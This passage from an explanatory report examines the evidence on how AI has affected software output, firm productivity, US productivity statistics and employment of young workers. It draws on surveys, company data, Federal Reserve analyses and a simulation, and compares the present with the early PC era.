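output = 1 / ∛(0.75 / *A*³ + 0.25)

where *A* is how many times more work arrives from the stage before, and people put in the same effort as they used to. If twice as much arrives, output rises by 43 percent. If ten times as much arrives, it rises by 59 percent, and no amount can raise it further. Over the five steps from code to release, these losses compound, so that even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. The economists call the model highly stylised. The actual rise was larger because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing changes for review, and the limit should loosen as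 they do more of it.

More software hasn't meant more use of new software either. New iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to roughly 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't increase. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. An insurer's claims tool wouldn't have trouble finding users, because they already work at the company. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that public code and app stores leave out software that firms write for themselves, so their study provides little direct evidence of how fast an insurer could build that tool.

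He and colleagues did study a company, one that sells software other businesses use to support their customers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant *pull requests*, batches of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for other influences on output, they used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same month as a comparison group.

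The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, while spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46 percent to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

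Their results are also relevant to training. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and rose further as they used it more, which suggests they were learning. The average gain was 32 percent after three months, 27 percent after six and 41 percent after nine, so time alone made little difference. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though heavy use could be either a cause or a result of high output.

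Reviewing all this code became the new constraint. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as automatic reviewers took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that measure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

This company was close to an ideal site, with no limit on AI spending and staff who build software for a living. He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. AI raised output by 44 percent in collections of code that the company had started since 2022. The most useful figure for an insurer or a hospital is the gain in older collections, which was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference, but most insurers have old code written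 in old languages.

Evidence from firms outside the software industry supports the same conclusion. Imas reports a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding tools. Eighteen months after the purchase, only about half of the engineers had started using the tools, even though engineers are comfortable with computers. Firms that sell software produced more of it. Firms that use software only internally, such as a retailer with a website or a bank with its own trading platform, saw no increase in output. The tools in the study were mostly older than today's agents, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, the study suggests that a shortage of code wasn't what limited output at firms that use software only internally.

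## Has use of AI changed output and the way firms work?

Executives' reports suggest that AI has not yet changed most businesses. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

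Executives would notice a reorganisation more easily than a small gain. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which can move by several percent in a year because prices rise or a big customer leaves. Few executives would have noticed if AI had added half a percent. Many firms also presumably started using AI partway through the three years. The answers are good evidence that AI hasn't transformed most of these firms, but they don't show that it had no effect.

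The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Only 75 percent expected their firms to be using AI by then, so most of the gain would have to come from firms that already use it.

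American executives were more hopeful, predicting a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percent a year. Even that is only half the 1.5-percentage-point increase in yearly productivity growth during the computer boom after 1995.

### Whether firms have reorganised

Ming Lu, an adviser to the investment firm KKR, blames the lack of results on how companies are organised. In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, he cites a McKinsey survey in which only 21 percent of organisations using AI had redesigned their workflows from end to end. Six percent reported an effect on operating profit of more than 5 percent, the same share as in 2025. Those firms were three times as likely as the others to have redesigned their workflows, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and making money, and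 McKinsey, a consultancy, has an interest in the finding because it sells advice on redesign.

Some work has changed without a formal redesign. Barr cites research by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who found that AI replaces people in particular tasks but hardly changes total employment, because workers spend the time saved on other tasks and firms expand elsewhere. He also cites a New York Fed survey in which far more of the firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off.

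Companies sound more enthusiastic about AI when they talk to investors. On earnings calls, they increasingly mention it when they discuss productivity improvements, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), although AI's effects aren't clear in national figures. Executives on these calls have spent shareholders' money on AI, so they have a reason to describe it as a success. I would give more weight to the answers Yotzov and colleagues collected, because they came from a survey run with central banks.

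### American productivity, raw and adjusted

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), published on 8 December. The official estimate a month earlier was 2.1 percent, as reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The figure rose because statisticians revised annualised growth in the third quarter to 4.9 percent, from a first estimate of 3.6 percent reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

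The table shows annualised growth in each of the four quarters. The first figure comes from Frey, the second from Fleming's *Q1 2026*, and the other two from Reuters.

| Quarter | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |

About half of the year's growth came in the last quarter. Growth in the other three averaged 1.6 percent, roughly the rate before the computer boom. One strong quarter is poor evidence of an AI boom, because quarterly figures vary widely and statisticians revise them. Growth over a full year is steadier, but it hasn't sped up as more people have used AI. Fleming puts it at 2.5 percent at the end of 2025 and 2.9 percent in early 2026, both above the latest figure.

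Growth has still been faster than before ChatGPT. In a San Francisco Fed note, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) compares the period since early 2023 with the computer boom and the years in between. She also calculates *total factor productivity*, the growth in output per hour that remains after subtracting the effects of more equipment, a more skilled workforce and more intensive use of existing resources. Of the national figures, it comes closest to measuring better ways of working.

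| Average yearly growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Li attributes much of the increase to investment and to firms using equipment and staff more intensively. Together these added 1.3 points a year to growth, nearly double their earlier contribution.

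Some of that investment went into data centres, so AI has probably already raised output per hour in this way. But a new data centre in Virginia increases the average amount of equipment per American worker even if an insurer in Ohio works as it did before.

Frey quotes a lower adjusted figure, growth of 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025, as evidence that nothing big was happening. One year of data is noisy too. Li's average over more than three years is a better guide, and it gives only slightly more evidence of an effect from AI.

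### Why Federal Reserve economists credit earlier causes

Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. In February, Barr had named some of the earlier causes. After the pandemic, firms couldn't find enough workers, so they invested in labour-saving equipment. Americans also started many more businesses. New businesses that survive tend to be more productive than old ones, and they force the old ones to improve.

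The timing supports this explanation. In September 2023, when productivity was already growing faster, only 3.7 percent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. But the timing is better evidence of what started the faster growth than of what sustained it. Firms no longer struggle to find workers as they did in 2021, so something else may have kept productivity growing faster, and Barr accepts that AI may have contributed more recently.

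If AI were behind the faster growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most, but Li finds that they mostly didn't. She compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution from 2006 to 2019. Of the four industries with the highest AI adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more than before.

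The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per hour in that sector has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, far faster than in the economy as a whole. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li, because an industry's contribution also depends on its size, and the two comparisons may cover different years.

The information sector includes software publishers and internet companies, which make many of the products that contain AI. Strong growth in this sector would be better evidence of wider change if growth at banks and hospitals followed. In the 1980s, computer makers became much more productive while most of their customers did not.

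### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard, who had surveyed Danish workers about ChatGPT, later used administrative records to look for effects on the workers' earnings and hours. They found no effects two years after adoption and could rule out any larger than 2 percent, as Esposito and Zhang report. In a standard Danish week of 37 hours, 2 percent is about 45 minutes.

That puts a tight limit on how much workers were affected, but a looser one on how much output changed. A clerk on a fixed salary who drafts letters faster still works 37 hours for the same pay. Her employer may get more letters, or she may have an easier afternoon, but neither would appear in records of earnings and hours.

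### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI has already affected employment comes from American payroll records. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment in this group fell by 16 percent relative to young people in less exposed occupations. (Waller's figure of 13 percent probably came from an earlier version of the study.)

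Experienced workers in the same occupations did better, which makes it harder to blame the decline on a slump in those occupations. The decline was also concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

Revelio Labs, which tracks employment through online professional profiles, repeated the analysis with its own data. By August 2026 it found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages. But it also found that firms using AI were adding staff faster than firms that weren't. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may be more willing to try it, but it is evidence against the idea that firms using AI are generally shrinking.

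AI may not explain the whole gap. Esposito and Zhang note that employment in computer systems design, the industry most exposed to language models, peaked in late 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, too late to have started the decline. Interest rates had risen sharply that year, and technology companies were ending a hiring spree. Firms that want to save money often stop recruiting graduates before they dismiss experienced staff, which would also hurt young workers most.

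Even so, I think AI probably explains part of the decline. A junior developer's first assignments are often small, well-defined pieces of code, which AI writes well. If so, some firms have changed how they divide up work without showing much gain in output yet.

### New firms

New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, so AI might affect how many firms start before it changes existing ones. Two 2026 studies that Esposito and Zhang summarise suggest this is happening. Marchesi and Tang rated industries by how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI could help more, and those firms were more likely to survive and grow. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries more exposed to AI. Those industries also gained jobs and paid higher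 wages.

Americans have been starting more businesses since the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing industries removes the part of that increase common to all of them, but not any extra increase that happened to occur in the industries suited to AI.

So far these firms haven't visibly changed national payrolls. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to the first quarter of 2026, job gains from newly opened workplaces were no larger in industries more exposed to language models. The new firms tend to be small, and a founder who works alone with AI doesn't appear on a payroll. Computing-era start-ups took twenty years to reach 42 percent of American jobs, so a few years of extra start-ups would not yet account for many.

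### A sudden gain and a slow one

Esposito and Zhang built a simulation to estimate how AI should have affected employment by now. Both work for micro1, which supplies AI developers with human experts, so they have some interest in people remaining necessary.

Their simulated AI improvement has two parts. The computing that AI uses becomes 50 percent more efficient, so producers hand more tasks to AI. Starting a new product also takes less of a founder's effort. The first part reduces the hours of paid work needed for each unit of output. But output also becomes cheaper, so customers eventually buy more, and new products create work of their own. Ignoring the hours spent on developing and maintaining products,

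paid hours = hours per unit × units produced

If hours per unit fall by 5 percent and sales rise by 5 percent, paid hours barely change. What happens in the meantime depends on how quickly sales catch up. An existing business can't find new customers overnight, so Esposito and Zhang assume that its output moves gradually towards the new target:

yearly change in output = 0.2 × (target output − current output)

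With a fixed target, the business closes half the gap in about three and a half years. The table compares three versions of the simulation. The percentages show paid hours relative to a world without the improvement.

| How the gain arrives | How existing firms' sales adjust | Lowest point | Recovery | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | At once | −0.07% | About 4 years | +0.27% |
| At once | Gradually | −4.6% | About 3 years | +0.32% |
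| Over seven years | Gradually | −0.23% | About 7 years | +0.32% |

In the second version, AI saves nearly 5 percent of paid hours immediately, before sales have time to grow. Firms hire a few people to develop new products, but total hours still fall by 4.6 percent. In the third version, which Esposito and Zhang matched to the actual pace of AI adoption, the savings build gradually. Sales grow almost fast enough to offset them, so hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent.

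The long-run gain is less certain than it appears in the table. If higher incomes lead people to work fewer hours than Esposito and Zhang assume, paid hours are still about half a percent below their original path after 15 years, even though people can afford to consume more.

### Why payroll data can't tell slow change from none

The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. If the lost hours came entirely from lost jobs, the sudden gain would eliminate more than 7 million of them. Esposito and Zhang reject the sudden gain because no job loss on that scale has happened. They also argue that a gain spread over only two years would probably have shown up as a stall in employment.

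The seven-year version would reduce employment by about 370,000 jobs at its lowest point, nearly four years after the gain begins, or roughly 8,000 jobs a month. The economy added about 20,000 jobs in June 2026 and lost about 23,000 in July, according to Li. To detect the loss, an economist would have to know what employment would have been without AI to within a quarter of a percent. The recovery from the pandemic and the shocks that followed it moved employment far more than that, and nobody can estimate their effects precisely enough to subtract them.

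Comparing industries should help, because many of those shocks affected exposed and unexposed industries alike. Esposito and Zhang followed workplaces that were already operating when ChatGPT came out, across 72 industries. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost an extra 1.1 percent of their 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from an extra loss of nearly 5 percent to a gain of more than 2 percent. That range includes no effect as well as effects that would matter a great deal to the people in those industries.

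Payroll figures should therefore look nearly the same whether AI is spreading slowly or having no effect. But according to Esposito and Zhang, if AI is spreading slowly, employers should cut back on hiring beginners for exposed jobs before total employment in any industry changes. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found such a cutback. This supports slow diffusion, though the evidence is weaker because the cutback has other plausible causes.

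The simulation also depends on an assumed 50 percent gain in efficiency. Payroll data rule out a sudden gain of about that size, but a much smaller sudden gain could have gone unnoticed.

### The PC at the same age

In November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, AI had had little visible effect on productivity figures. The same was true of computers in 1985, four years after the IBM PC's release, and the productivity boom was still a decade away. As Fortune (2026) points out, the gains from computers were only delayed.

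In 1985 it would have been wrong to conclude that computers would never raise productivity, or to expect a boom by 1990. A small effect after four years is therefore a poor reason to dismiss AI. It is also no evidence that AI is following the PC's timetable, because the effect in 2026 could look much the same whether a boom was coming in 2028 or in 2037.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed think AI may be much further along than the PC was in 1985. Their paper *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to sort the past 70 years into periods of fast and slow productivity growth and estimate the chance that the economy is now in a fast one. At the end of 2025, that chance was 57 percent based on output per hour but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

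They found a similar split at the start of the computer boom. From 1996, output per hour grew faster than total factor productivity, much as it has recently. When they gave the model only the data up to 1997, they couldn't tell with confidence that a boom had started. People at the time knew even less, because they were working with figures that statisticians later revised.

If 2026 resembles 1996, AI has reached in about four years a stage that the PC took about fifteen to reach. But firms may invest heavily and then be disappointed, which would produce the same split. The comparison is based on only one earlier boom, and the economists offer it only as a reason for "cautious optimism".

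### How large an effect the figures leave room for

The productivity figures set a rough upper limit on what AI has done so far. Since early 2023, total factor productivity has grown by about 2.3 percent in all. At its earlier pace, it would have grown by about 1.6 percent. If AI caused the whole difference, it has made the economy about 0.65 percent more efficient.

That can be set against the 6.3 percent of working hours in which Americans used AI in May 2026:

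extra output per AI-assisted hour = 0.65 / 6.3 ≈ 10 percent

On this calculation, people produce 10 percent more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it. The estimate is very rough, and the rounding in Li's figures alone could make it 5 or 15 percent. But if AI had doubled what people produce in the hours they use it, the economy would be about 6 percent more efficient, nearly three times the total improvement since early 2023. Either AI doesn't save that much time in ordinary use, or people haven't turned the time into output that statisticians can measure.

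Barr cites an estimate that AI could add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. The upper figure would match what computers and the internet added in the late 1990s. AI is very unlikely to have added 0.9 points a year since 2023, because total factor productivity grew by only 0.7 percent a year from all causes. It could have added 0.3 points a year if growth from other sources slowed slightly.

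These limits apply to an average over three years in which AI was improving and people were learning to use it, so they would not reveal a much larger effect that began in the summer of 2026. They also leave out the new routines and skills that firms may be building, which should raise productivity later if the productivity J-curve holds. AI agents that can do a day's work unaided are too new to have affected any of these figures much.
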